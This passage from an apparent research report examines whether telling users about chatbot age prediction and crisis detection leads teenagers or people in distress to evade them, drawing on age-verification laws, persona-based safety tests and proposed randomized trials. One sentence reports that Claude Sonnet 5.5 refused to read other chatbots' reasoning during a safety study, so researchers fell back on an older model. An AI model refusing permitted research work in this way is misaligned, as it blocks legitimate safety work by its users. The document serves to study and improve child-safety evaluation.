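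Teenagers in group B may read about the signals online, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers also need to count separately the minors who close their accounts in response to the notice, because their departure changes recall too.

OpenAI plans to launch age prediction later in the European Union than elsewhere. Because the detector and the explanation of it appeared at about the same time, comparing the EU with other places would show the effect of having age prediction, not of telling people about it.

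### Searches after age-verification laws

US states have created a similar natural experiment by passing age-verification laws at different times. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws as of January 2026. The first of these laws, Louisiana's in January 2023, requires sites with substantial adult content to check visitors' ages.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google search data to compare states with and without age-verification laws, following an analysis they had planned in advance. For each state with a law, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed a similar path before the law. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest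 site that complied were 51% lower than expected. Searches for a large site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher. The results held under many alternative versions of the analysis.

These percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many people moved from one site to the other. They also measure searches, although Lang and colleagues found that searches for the two sites closely tracked visits. Most importantly, the data don't include anyone's age, so they can't separate minors evading an age check from adults who didn't want to upload their ID.

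British data suggest how much that distinction can matter. In *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, Jain cites figures from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before age checks became compulsory in July 2025 to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. The Independent noted that Ofcom's data couldn't separate minors from adults concerned about privacy.

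Surveys of children suggest that adults, rather than teenagers evading age checks, probably accounted for most of the summer's surge in VPN use. Freeman-Tayler (2025), in *New data shows no rise in children’s VPN use*, found no evidence that children were using VPNs to get around the new checks. Research by the charity Childnet, described in UK Safer Internet Centre's *New research from Childnet into VPNs*, also concluded that children weren't behind the reported surge, though one young person told the researchers that many people they knew were using VPNs a lot more. In Ofcom figures reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check. Some children may not admit to bypassing a check, but people also use VPNs for other reasons.

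### Australia's under-16 rules

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. For *Early days Early Insights* (2026), eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed families shortly before the rules began and again three months after. It reported that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

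The number of accounts that remain does not measure evasion. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that around half of the teenagers still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age, so they had no check to evade. Use of social media also fell by only five percentage points, about half as much as account ownership, which suggests that some children kept using the platforms without an account. A company that tracked users only by account would record those children as having left.

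### Altered tags on Instagram

The closest parallel to crisis detection is Instagram's restriction of tags used to share content that promotes eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied how users replaced the tags with altered spellings. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with these spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders. The restriction may have left some of the most troubled users under labels that a word filter wouldn't recognise. The people who adopted the new spellings may also have been more troubled from the start.

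Spelling can change for reasons unrelated to moderation. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million posts from the same community and found that altered spellings became more common over time. They point out that distinctive language helps a group build solidarity and set itself apart. A teenager may have copied a spelling because her friends used it, without knowing that Instagram had restricted the original. If a chatbot's users started describing distress in new words after a notice, researchers would have to rule out the same explanation, for instance by checking whether the words also spread among people who never got the notice.

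Chancellor suggested that Instagram let people search for the tags but put links to help organisations on the page. Anthropic's helpline banner is similar. It informs users without taking anything away, so they have less reason to avoid it.

### Why reactions to restrictions don't measure disclosure

Instagram users lost access to tags, visitors to adult sites had to prove their age, and Australian children were supposed to lose their accounts. In each case, people reacted to losing something, and researchers did not compare them with people who faced the same restriction but knew less about it.

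The data from Instagram, the US states, the UK and Australia don't separate the effect of a restriction from the effect of users knowing about it. Suppose 4% of users try to get around a system when there is no restriction, and 10% do when there is a restriction that everyone knows about. The six-point difference includes both effects. If 9% would have tried under a restriction that nobody had explained, the explanation added one point, but if only 5% would have, it added five.

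The search data are relevant to the motive to evade, since they suggest that many people will go elsewhere to avoid handing over an ID. But a company that has already decided to use age prediction can't attribute that reaction to its notice.

The Australian regulator, eSafety, came closer to observing the effect of a notice. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that messages on some platforms had encouraged under-16s to attempt an age check even when they had previously said they were under 16. These messages combined a notice of what was happening with an invitation to take the check. OpenAI's email to users it moves to the teen version includes a similar prompt to verify their age, so it could lead minors to try as well as the adults it's meant for. But eSafety had no comparison group of children who got a message without the invitation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

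Cranor (2026) varied what people were told in an experiment on access to R-rated romantic media. The age-verification method affected whether people chose to verify, but reassurances about how their data would be handled did not. Only 881 people completed the final survey, or about 94 per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. If about half of each group verified and the comparison used groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to roughly 14 percentage points. Because the messages covered data handling rather than how a detector recognises people, the experiment is evidence about whether a reassuring notice reduces withdrawal, but not about whether a notice describing a detector's signals increases evasion.

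## Tests with simulated teenagers and people in distress

Chat logs seldom reveal a user's true age or state of mind, so researchers can test detectors with simulated personas instead. A simulated persona is a tester or language model playing a defined user, such as a distressed 14-year-old. Researchers choose the persona's age and how much danger she is in, so they know what a detector should find. They can also repeat her conversation with a single thing changed. However, they can't know whether a real 14-year-old would have written the same messages.

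### How to build a persona

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) based their personas on ten profiles written by clinicians. Each profile combined details such as age with one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and one of three levels of openness. Without some profiles that carry no risk, a detector that flagged everyone would look perfect. Keeping openness separate from risk helps in studying disclosure, because a notice about detection may change how openly someone talks without lowering their risk.

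The persona's messages can come from a script or from an adaptive simulator, a language model that reads the profile and the conversation so far and then writes the next message. With a script, every chatbot gets the same messages, but the simulated user can't answer the chatbot's questions. An adaptive simulator can answer them, but its messages vary somewhat between runs, so researchers repeat each conversation several times. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 30 profiles three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

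Researchers then check whether the messages are realistic, usually by asking clinicians to read some. They also score the chatbot's replies. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge model rated how serious a risk each user message expressed, and whether each reply recognised, partly recognised or missed it. A conversation got the top rating if the chatbot recognised at least 60% of the risky messages and never missed a suicide plan or action. The middle rating, for partly recognising the risk, was much easier to get. A chatbot that recognised two risky messages out of ten and ignored the rest would still get it.

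### SAFE-Teen

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all of these steps to test how 18 chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each describing a teenager's age, history, current trouble and available support. For each one, they also wrote an opening message and listed facts the teenager could reveal later. A second clinician checked whether the age, wording and level of risk sounded right.

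The researchers let each conversation run to a certain point, copied it, and gave the simulated teenager a different reaction in each copy:

| What the chatbot has just done | How the teenager reacts in different copies |
|---|---|
| Asked about something the teenager hasn't shared | Says it plainly, shares part of it, hints at it or denies it |
| Suggested outside help | Accepts or declines |
| Refused a request or set a limit | Accepts, asks in another way or keeps pressing |

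Everything before the branching point is identical, so later differences come from the teenager's reaction or from chance. Branching turned 106 scenarios into 983 versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. Mock and colleagues ran the versions with and without a "teen-aware prompt", hidden instructions that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and set safety rules for that age group. They scored 32,555 conversations in total.

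To choose a simulator, four clinicians rated ten conversations without knowing which of two models had played the teenager. They called GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. That is encouraging, but the check was small and involved no teenagers. The clinicians judged only how the persona sounded. Because the researchers assigned its reactions, SAFE-Teen can show what happens when a teenager holds something back, but it can't measure how often real teenagers do.

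Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the conversations on 22 safety criteria. As a check, ten clinicians had rated 30 of the conversations, and the model matched their majority view on 91% of ratings. Most of those ratings were that a criterion didn't apply. Where one did apply, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 across 58 ratings. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55 across the full set, so a perfect judge may not be possible.

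The teen-aware prompt roughly approximates a mode switch, so comparing the two conditions gives some idea of what minors lose when age prediction fails to identify them.

| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
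| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

These failure rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch. When Mock and colleagues compared matched conversations, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Some of the improvement was partial. On emotional dependence, full passes rose from about 4% to 18%, and most of the other replies that stopped failing met the criterion only in part.

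On these figures, a teenager who evades age prediction loses a good deal of protection against emotional dependence. But the chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk just as often when they knew the user's age, so evasion would make little difference there. The companies' own teen modes may do better or worse than a single prompt.

The SAFE-Teen results also show why researchers should record detection and response separately. Nine of the chatbots save their reasoning, the text they generate before replying. When the teenager had fully disclosed a detail that clinicians considered important, the reasoning identified it as a safety concern 89% of the time, compared with 79% after a partial disclosure. Replies failed in 66% of cases when the reasoning didn't identify the risk, in 58% when it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the criterion required, and in 14%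 when it included both. If a notice were followed by fewer mentions of a hotline, researchers would need to find out whether the chatbot had failed to detect the distress or had detected it and responded badly.

### When a simulated user declines help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) used a script instead of an adaptive persona. They ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

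Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. They differed greatly in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 out of ten, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

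A model can stop referring a user to help and still address the danger. While the user was refusing help, nearly every reply from the four Claude models included a question about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent with referrals, included one in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. It's also unclear whether more persistence is better, since a person who hears the same hotline number ten times may leave. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user.

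The change of subject is the most useful part for studying disclosure, because someone who reads a notice and regrets having spoken might also change the subject. After the change, 53.6% of conversations included a new referral. The odds of a new referral were about ten times higher if the user had stated an intention to act than if they had only wished to be dead. This suggests that many chatbots were still responding to what the user had said earlier. Researchers who looked only at the latest messages would miss this and could mistake a change of subject for successful evasion.

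The scripted user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time. A teenager who explained why she couldn't call anyone might get a different response.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT

Mock et al. and Nepal et al. reached the chatbots through programming interfaces, which leave out features such as age prediction and parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the consumer version of ChatGPT. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August and half after (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

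For the age-prediction test, the testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents would, about middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents to drive them. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over seven days in more than 160 new chats. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to teen mode, even after testers said outright that they were 13. Its replies correctly gave the user's age as 13, so the chat model had picked up the information even though the account's classification did not change.

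OpenAI classifies accounts, not prompts, so the number of prompts makes this result look more precise than it is. If there were six accounts, a detector that caught 39% of such accounts within a week would still miss all six about one time in 20. OpenAI's system also uses patterns over time and the age of the account, for which a week may be too short. Fowler (2026) answered that defence for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, arguing that seven days is a long time for a child to spend without the protections. That is a fair point about safety, but the test can't show how many minors the system catches after a month.

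Before the crisis test, child psychiatrists picked 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The testers ran those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, both before and after the launch.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
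| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If each prompt ran once in each period, the ten-point fall in hotline mentions has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points from sampling error alone. The change also varied widely by topic. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen version isn't necessarily the cause. It also didn't calculate how well its raters agreed.

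OpenAI has mainly disputed the test of parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The institute received four alerts in its broader crisis tests, which ran for weeks. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

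OpenAI told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and afterwards added this to its help pages. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the company also suggested a technical issue might have delayed messages. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI later told Marketplace, in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. In that statement, OpenAI did not specifically dispute the age-prediction or hotline results.

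The institute's explanation and OpenAI's are hard to test separately, because the accounts with a long history of crisis conversations had also been linked for a long time. The accounts linked for more than three hours are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute doesn't say how many there were. A better test would link new accounts a day or more before the first conversation. If explicit messages still produced no alerts, the delay in linking couldn't be the reason.

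Both sides also have a stake in the result. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media sponsored and OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law, a California law on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance that takes effect in July 2027. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. Engadget names the OpenAI Foundation as one of the institute's funders.

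### Matched personas with and without a notice

All of these tests measure safeguards, and none of them varied what the simulated user knew about detection. Common Sense Media's testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch, so nothing OpenAI told users could have changed what the testers wrote. Using the same prompts was the right choice for comparing two versions of ChatGPT, but it meant the test couldn't show whether people write differently once they know about detection, which a study of disclosure has to observe.

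The missing test would give copies of one persona different information. One copy would get no notice, another a general notice, and a third a signal notice. A fourth would get an unrelated text of similar length, in case any extra text changes how the simulator writes. Only the simulator should see the notice, because the chatbot might behave differently if it read it too. To test a switch notice, researchers could use SAFE-Teen's branching method, running the conversation until the mode switch, copying it, and telling only one of the two simulated users about the switch.

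The researchers would then compare recall. In this invented example, 400 personas, all of them minors or people in crisis, each have one conversation without a notice and one with it:

| | Caught with the notice | Missed with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without the notice | 280 | 40 |
| Missed without the notice | 16 | 64 |

Recall is 320/400, or 80%, without the notice and 296/400, or 74%, with it. Only the personas whose result changed affect the difference:

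(16 − 40) / 400 = −6 points

If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −9.6 to −2.4 points. Matching narrows the interval, since two separate groups of 400 would give one from about −11.8 to −0.2. Researchers would write perhaps 40 profiles and run each ten times, so the pairs won't be fully independent, and they should calculate the interval from differences between profiles.

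Repeated runs also show how much of the change is noise. Even when no notice is shown, the same persona can be caught in one conversation and missed in the next, so the 16 who became detectable may not have been reacting to the notice. Comparing profiles can reveal opposite reactions that cancel out in the average. For instance, the notice might make a profile that wants help easier to catch and a profile that wants privacy harder to catch.

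A fall in recall doesn't prove evasion. The simulator needs to be able to end the conversation so that the test can record withdrawal. Researchers could also use the separate ratings from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. If personas who read the notice express less serious risk, the notice has changed what they say. If they express the same risk but the detector misses it more often, the notice has changed how they say it. The test should also include matched adults and people who aren't in crisis, since a notice that helps adults correct an error has a benefit to weigh against any loss of recall.

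The chatbot's replies could spoil the comparison by contradicting the disclosure. Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT telling a tester on a linked 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental alerts were on. A simulated teenager who had read that parents might receive an alert would not know which account to believe. Researchers would need to record such replies and repeat the analysis without those conversations.

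Outsiders could run part of this test. If a crisis detector displays a helpline banner, they can see when it has been triggered. Silent routing is harder to observe, and age prediction takes longer to test because some of its signals build up over weeks. The company could test much faster by feeding invented conversations and usage records directly into its detector.

### What users could do and how many would try

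Even a well-run persona test would measure only part of the effect of disclosure. For age prediction, the fall in recall caused by evasion is roughly

r × q × k

where r is recall without the notice, q is the share of detected minors who try to evade because of the notice, and k is the share of those attempts that succeed. Personas can help estimate r and k. They can't provide q, because the simulator tries as often as its instructions and training lead it to.

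Suppose recall is 80% and half of all attempts to evade detection succeed. If the notice leads 2% of detected minors to try, recall falls by 0.8 points. If it leads 30% to try, recall falls by 12 points. A persona test would give the same result in both cases, because it shows what informed users could exploit but not how many would. People can game a system much less than expected. In the Kenyan phone experiment, they gamed the standard formula much less than the cost model predicted.

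A simulator also differs from a teenager in ways that affect k. It has the notice in front of it at every message, while many students couldn't remember the details of the monitoring forms they had signed. It keeps going when a teenager might get bored, and it may be better at rewording than most 14-year-olds. But teenagers can share tips with friends for months, so they could succeed more often than the simulator. Safety training could also make a model less likely to play someone who hides suicidal thoughts. Mock and colleagues ran into a related problem when Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to read the chatbots' reasoning, so they had to use an older model for that analysis.

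Researchers could compare the simulator's reactions with those of real people before relying on it. In the trial by Ford and colleagues, for instance, a doctor's promise of confidentiality raised teenagers' willingness to disclose by 7.5 points. If simulated teenagers who hear the trial's recordings shift by 40 points, or don't shift at all, researchers have little reason to trust their reactions to a chatbot's notice. Even a close match would be weak support, because the model may have learned the published result in training.

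Running two versions of each persona would help. The first would read the notice and carry on with its original conversation, while the second would have instructions to avoid detection. The first is closer to an ordinary user, but its behavior still depends on how accurately the simulator predicts what people do. The second tests how much a determined user gains from the notice.

### When a detector catches too little to measure evasion

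A detector with very low recall creates a floor effect: the result is so close to zero that it can hardly fall further. In the formula, a small r makes the product small no matter how many people try to evade detection or how well they succeed.

| Recall without the notice | Share who try | Share who succeed | Fall in recall | 95% margin of error with 2,000 minors per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
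| 80% | 30% | 50% | 12 points | ±2.7 points |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.75 points | ±1.3 points |
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 0 | – |

In the first row, researchers would easily see the effect. In the second, minors evade as often and as successfully, but the fall is smaller than the margin of error. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the notice was harmless.

Common Sense Media's age-prediction test appears to match the last row. If new adult accounts stay in the adult version for a week after the user says she is 13, a notice can't make them any harder to catch during that week, so a persona test on them would find no evasion whatever the notice's wording. The result would be different for accounts that OpenAI's system does catch, perhaps after months of use, and those are the accounts to test a notice on.

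Researchers should therefore first measure recall without a notice, using personas who openly reveal their age or distress. If the detector misses most of them, fixing the detector or finding accounts on which it works makes more sense than adding personas. Researchers should also report the loss as a share of the cases the detector would otherwise have caught. That share is 15% in both of the first two rows, although estimating it in the second would require a far larger sample.

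The same problem can arise with a poorly chosen outcome. ChatGPT never named a hotline in response to Common Sense Media's eating-disorder prompts, either before or after the launch, so counting hotlines would show no effect of a notice on those conversations. Counting replies that gave any medical resource could show an effect, since 78% did so before the launch and 83% after.

Crisis detection in general has much more room to get worse. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested nearly always recommended help when someone spoke openly about suicidal thoughts, while those in SAFE-Teen failed about half the time when the signs were indirect. The two studies used different chatbots and scoring, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of speaking less openly. But if a notice led people to hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them, recall could fall a lot.

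When a floor effect hides evasion, the result also goes out of date as soon as the detector improves. Suppose a company publishes its signals while recall is 5%, finds no measurable evasion, and later raises recall to 80%. If minors try to evade detection as often as before and succeed at the same rate, the same disclosure now lowers recall by 12 points instead of less than one.

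## How to design a randomized trial of disclosure

No AI developer appears to have published a randomised trial of whether telling users about teen or crisis detection makes more of them evade it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of a model on prepared test prompts, so it doesn't measure how users behave. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports an OpenAI comparison in which teenagers who had received ChatGPT for Teens sent more messages about learning than those still waiting for it. Mint doesn't say whether OpenAI chose at random who got access first, and the comparison covers the whole teen version, not a notice about it.

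According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI said that teens took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many chats would end that soon without a reminder, so this figure means little unless it is compared with similar conversations that had none.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a trial with chatbot users. It followed 45 American adults for two weeks in a field study, using a browser extension that flagged problems in a chatbot's replies, such as overconfidence. The extension recorded the flags but hid them in the first week, then showed them in the second. Participants questioned or checked the reply after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant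 across participants.

The flags concerned the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's. They were also hidden from everyone in the first week, so a change in what people used the chatbot for could have created or masked an effect. The hidden flags are still worth copying because they mark the moments when a notice would have appeared, which gives researchers a baseline for what people do next when they don't see one.

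### Four arms with the same protections

A trial needs to give different notices to similar users over the same period. For one detector, the arms could look like this:

| Arm | What users read at the start | What they read when a mode switch happens |
|---|---|---|
| Current wording | Whatever the company shows now | Whatever the company shows now |
| General notice | That the detector exists | Nothing extra |
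| Signal notice | That it exists, and which kinds of signal it uses | Nothing extra |
| Switch notice | That the detector exists | That the chatbot has switched modes for them |

ChatGPT's current wording already gives some notice, so it can't serve as a no-notice condition. For age prediction, OpenAI already gives a signal notice and a switch notice. To run the general and signal arms on ChatGPT, it would have to delay the switch notice for some users, which would leave some adults in teen mode for longer. For safety routing, the current wording is closer to a general notice that few users have read.

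The detector, its threshold and the protections must be the same in every arm. If the company made teen mode less strict for users who got the switch notice, fewer of them might evade it because it restricted them less. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes an earlier study of Facebook comments that illustrates the problem. Users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed a comment and notified them, but the researchers found no significant effect when Facebook only hid the comment. Removal is also a harsher penalty than hiding, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the notice from that of the penalty.

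The notices should also match in tone and length. In the Reddit experiment described in *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a chatbot invited users to discuss a comment that moderators had recently removed. In many of the conversations, participants became defensive and found the bot condescending. The researchers recruited a new group and changed the invitation, the opening message and the bot's manner all at once, so comparing the two groups can't show which change mattered. A switch notice that points to a particular message may also make people defensive, and researchers could mistake that reaction for an effect of disclosure itself.

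Researchers then have to check that users saw the notice. Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, to test whether hiding offensive content changes behaviour. In the first trial, the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because a comment stayed visible until someone reported it. None of the 11 other measures changed significantly, but the filter may have been too weak to affect them. In the second trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but nothing else changed except possibly one measure of what people saw.

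If only 12% of users read the notice, finding no increase in evasion could mean either that disclosure has no effect or that too few people read it. The company can log whether and for how long the notice appeared on screen, and ask a small random sample from each arm what they think the chatbot detects. It shouldn't ask everyone, because the question reveals that something is being detected.

### Assigning accounts before detection

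The company should randomly assign accounts before its detector flags anyone, and show the notice to the disclosure group at their next visit. A trial that enrolled users when they were first flagged would leave out everyone who had already avoided being flagged.

Members entered the second Nextdoor trial when they visited any part of the site, so everyone was active on their first day and activity spiked in both groups. Without a comparison group, the fall after that spike could look like members withdrawing because of the treatment. Grüning and Katsaros therefore compared how much each group changed from before enrolment to after it.

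Each person should stay in one arm, even if they have several accounts. Otherwise, a teenager with two accounts might see two different notices and learn more by comparing them than either was meant to reveal. The company can reduce this risk by assigning all accounts in a household or on a device to the same arm, though it won't catch every duplicate.

Retraining the detector during the trial can also let one arm affect another. OpenAI continuously refines its age-prediction model. If users in the signal arm change their topics and the company retrains the model on everyone's data, the model will start scoring users in the other arms differently too. The company should keep one version fixed throughout the trial, or at least run a fixed copy to measure outcomes.

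### Outcomes that keep leaving apart from evading

| Outcome | Age prediction | Crisis detection |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | More confirmed minors end up in the adult version after changing their words or habits | The detector misses more independently confirmed crises, or people describe the same danger more mildly |
| Error correction | More misclassified adults leave teen mode | More people who aren't in crisis get their usual model back |
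| Withdrawal | Fewer messages and return visits, more closed accounts | The same, plus conversations that end soon after a notice |
| Help-seeking | More teenagers open support pages or link a parent's account | More people open a helpline link, name a trusted contact or say they have told someone |

Retries after a mode switch are a useful early measure, but a user may retry to evade detection, correct an error or clarify what they meant. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the conversation to label retries.

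The trial has to treat withdrawal as an outcome from the start, because the usual practice of dropping missing data would erase it, as it did in the Kenyan phone experiment. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study of R-rated media that Cranor described, avoided this problem. It randomly assigned 1,635 adults to mock age checks and counted declining the check as a valid result, even if the person just closed the browser tab.

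| Age check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate based on an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a photo of the face | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the check | 24% |
| Government ID, with that promise and a promise to delete identifying information | 27% |
| Government ID with a check that the person is really present | 18% |

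If Lin and colleagues had analysed only the people who completed a check, they would have missed their main result. The differences among the first three ID conditions are small enough to be due to chance.

Company logs also cover only what happens on the service, so a person who closes the chatbot and phones a friend looks the same as one who closes it and tells nobody. A short optional survey some days later could help, but researchers should be wary of self-reported reactions. In *Safety Nudges*, 44 of 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, and 32 associated it with asking more follow-up questions. But when participants rated how often they asked them each week, the average fell slightly. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that greater awareness didn't consistently change behaviour.

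Some of their participants also took the label "No issues detected" to mean that a reply was accurate, although it meant only that the tool had found nothing. Similarly, if users know that the chatbot announces every switch, a 15-year-old who gets no switch notice may conclude that she has passed as an adult. Researchers therefore need to measure evasion among everyone in the switch arm, including users who never got a notice.

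### When evasion hides itself

The main difficulty in any such trial is that a detector can't count the people who evade it. Suppose each arm contains 1,000 true cases, and the detector flags 800 of them under the current wording and 700 after a signal notice. Recall may have fallen from 80% to 70%, which would be serious evasion. Or 125 people may have left before the detector could flag them, in which case it caught 700 of the remaining 875 and its recall is still 80%.

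We can't tell from the flags alone which of the two explanations is right, or whether both are partly right. In crisis detection, the number of crises may itself have changed. If a notice led some people to seek help early, 125 fewer people might reach the point of crisis, and the fall in flags would be a good outcome.

A second classifier that the notice doesn't describe can help. It should rely on different signals from the main one and serve only to measure the result. Suppose it catches 40% of true cases, and researchers confirm that they are genuine:

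| | Current wording | Notice, and more people evade | Notice, and 125 people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases still using the chatbot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 875 |
| Flagged by the main detector | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Caught by the second classifier | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Caught by both | 320 | 280 | 280 |
| Estimated recall of the main detector | 320/400 = 80% | 280/400 = 70% | 280/350 = 80% |

The second classifier finds a sample of true cases without using the main detector, so researchers can estimate the main detector's recall as the share of those cases it also flagged. The notice can remain truthful as long as it presents its signals as examples, as OpenAI's list does.

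This works only if evading the main detector doesn't also hide people from the second classifier. If the 100 extra evaders evaded both, the second classifier would catch 360 cases, and the main detector would have flagged 280 of them. Estimated recall would be 78% instead of the true 70%, and most of the evasion would go unnoticed. The risk is smaller for age prediction, where one classifier could use topics and the other account history. In crisis detection, both classifiers would probably read the same messages, and neither can detect someone who has stopped talking about how they feel.

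### Human labels and confirmed ages

Clinicians can provide a check that doesn't depend on any classifier by reading a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from every arm, without knowing which notice the user saw or whether the detector flagged the conversation. Someone else should first remove any mention of the notice, because a user who writes "I know you're checking for this" reveals the arm.

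Missed crises are hard to count because crises are rare and successful evaders end up among the conversations that look harmless. Suppose two million conversations pass both classifiers unflagged, and clinicians read a random 4,000 of them. If they find two crises, the best estimate for the full two million is 1,000, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 120 to 3,600 plausible. That range is far too wide to compare one arm with another. The company can have clinicians read more of the conversations with borderline scores and weight the results accordingly, but evaders who score very low will remain hard to count.

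A language model could label far more conversations than people could, provided that researchers check its labels against human ones. In *Safety Nudges*, two researchers agreed on how to label 45 of 50 reactions. A model labeled those 45 without being given the week each message came from. It matched the researchers 86.7% of the time on whether the user had directly questioned the reply, but 60% of the time on more detailed categories. Elangovan and colleagues therefore used only the broad category for their statistical test. A disclosure trial might likewise get reliable labels for "expresses suicidal thoughts" long before it gets them for "is playing down suicidal thoughts".

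For age prediction, researchers can recruit people whose birth dates they have confirmed and keep the dates from the detector. They then know from the first day how many minors are in each arm, and can keep those who leave in the calculation. Confirming ages only at the end is easier but risky. In the mock age checks, about three quarters of adults wouldn't provide an ID, and those who do may differ from the rest. Minors who have just passed as adults have even less reason to cooperate. If a notice also changes who agrees to the check, the confirmed samples in the two arms will not be comparable.

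The trial has to include minors who claim to be adults. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up are easier to find, but they can't replace this group because OpenAI already puts them in the teen version. Researchers who know that a participant is a minor can't ignore it, which raises questions about consent and stopping rules.

### Why flagged users make a misleading comparison

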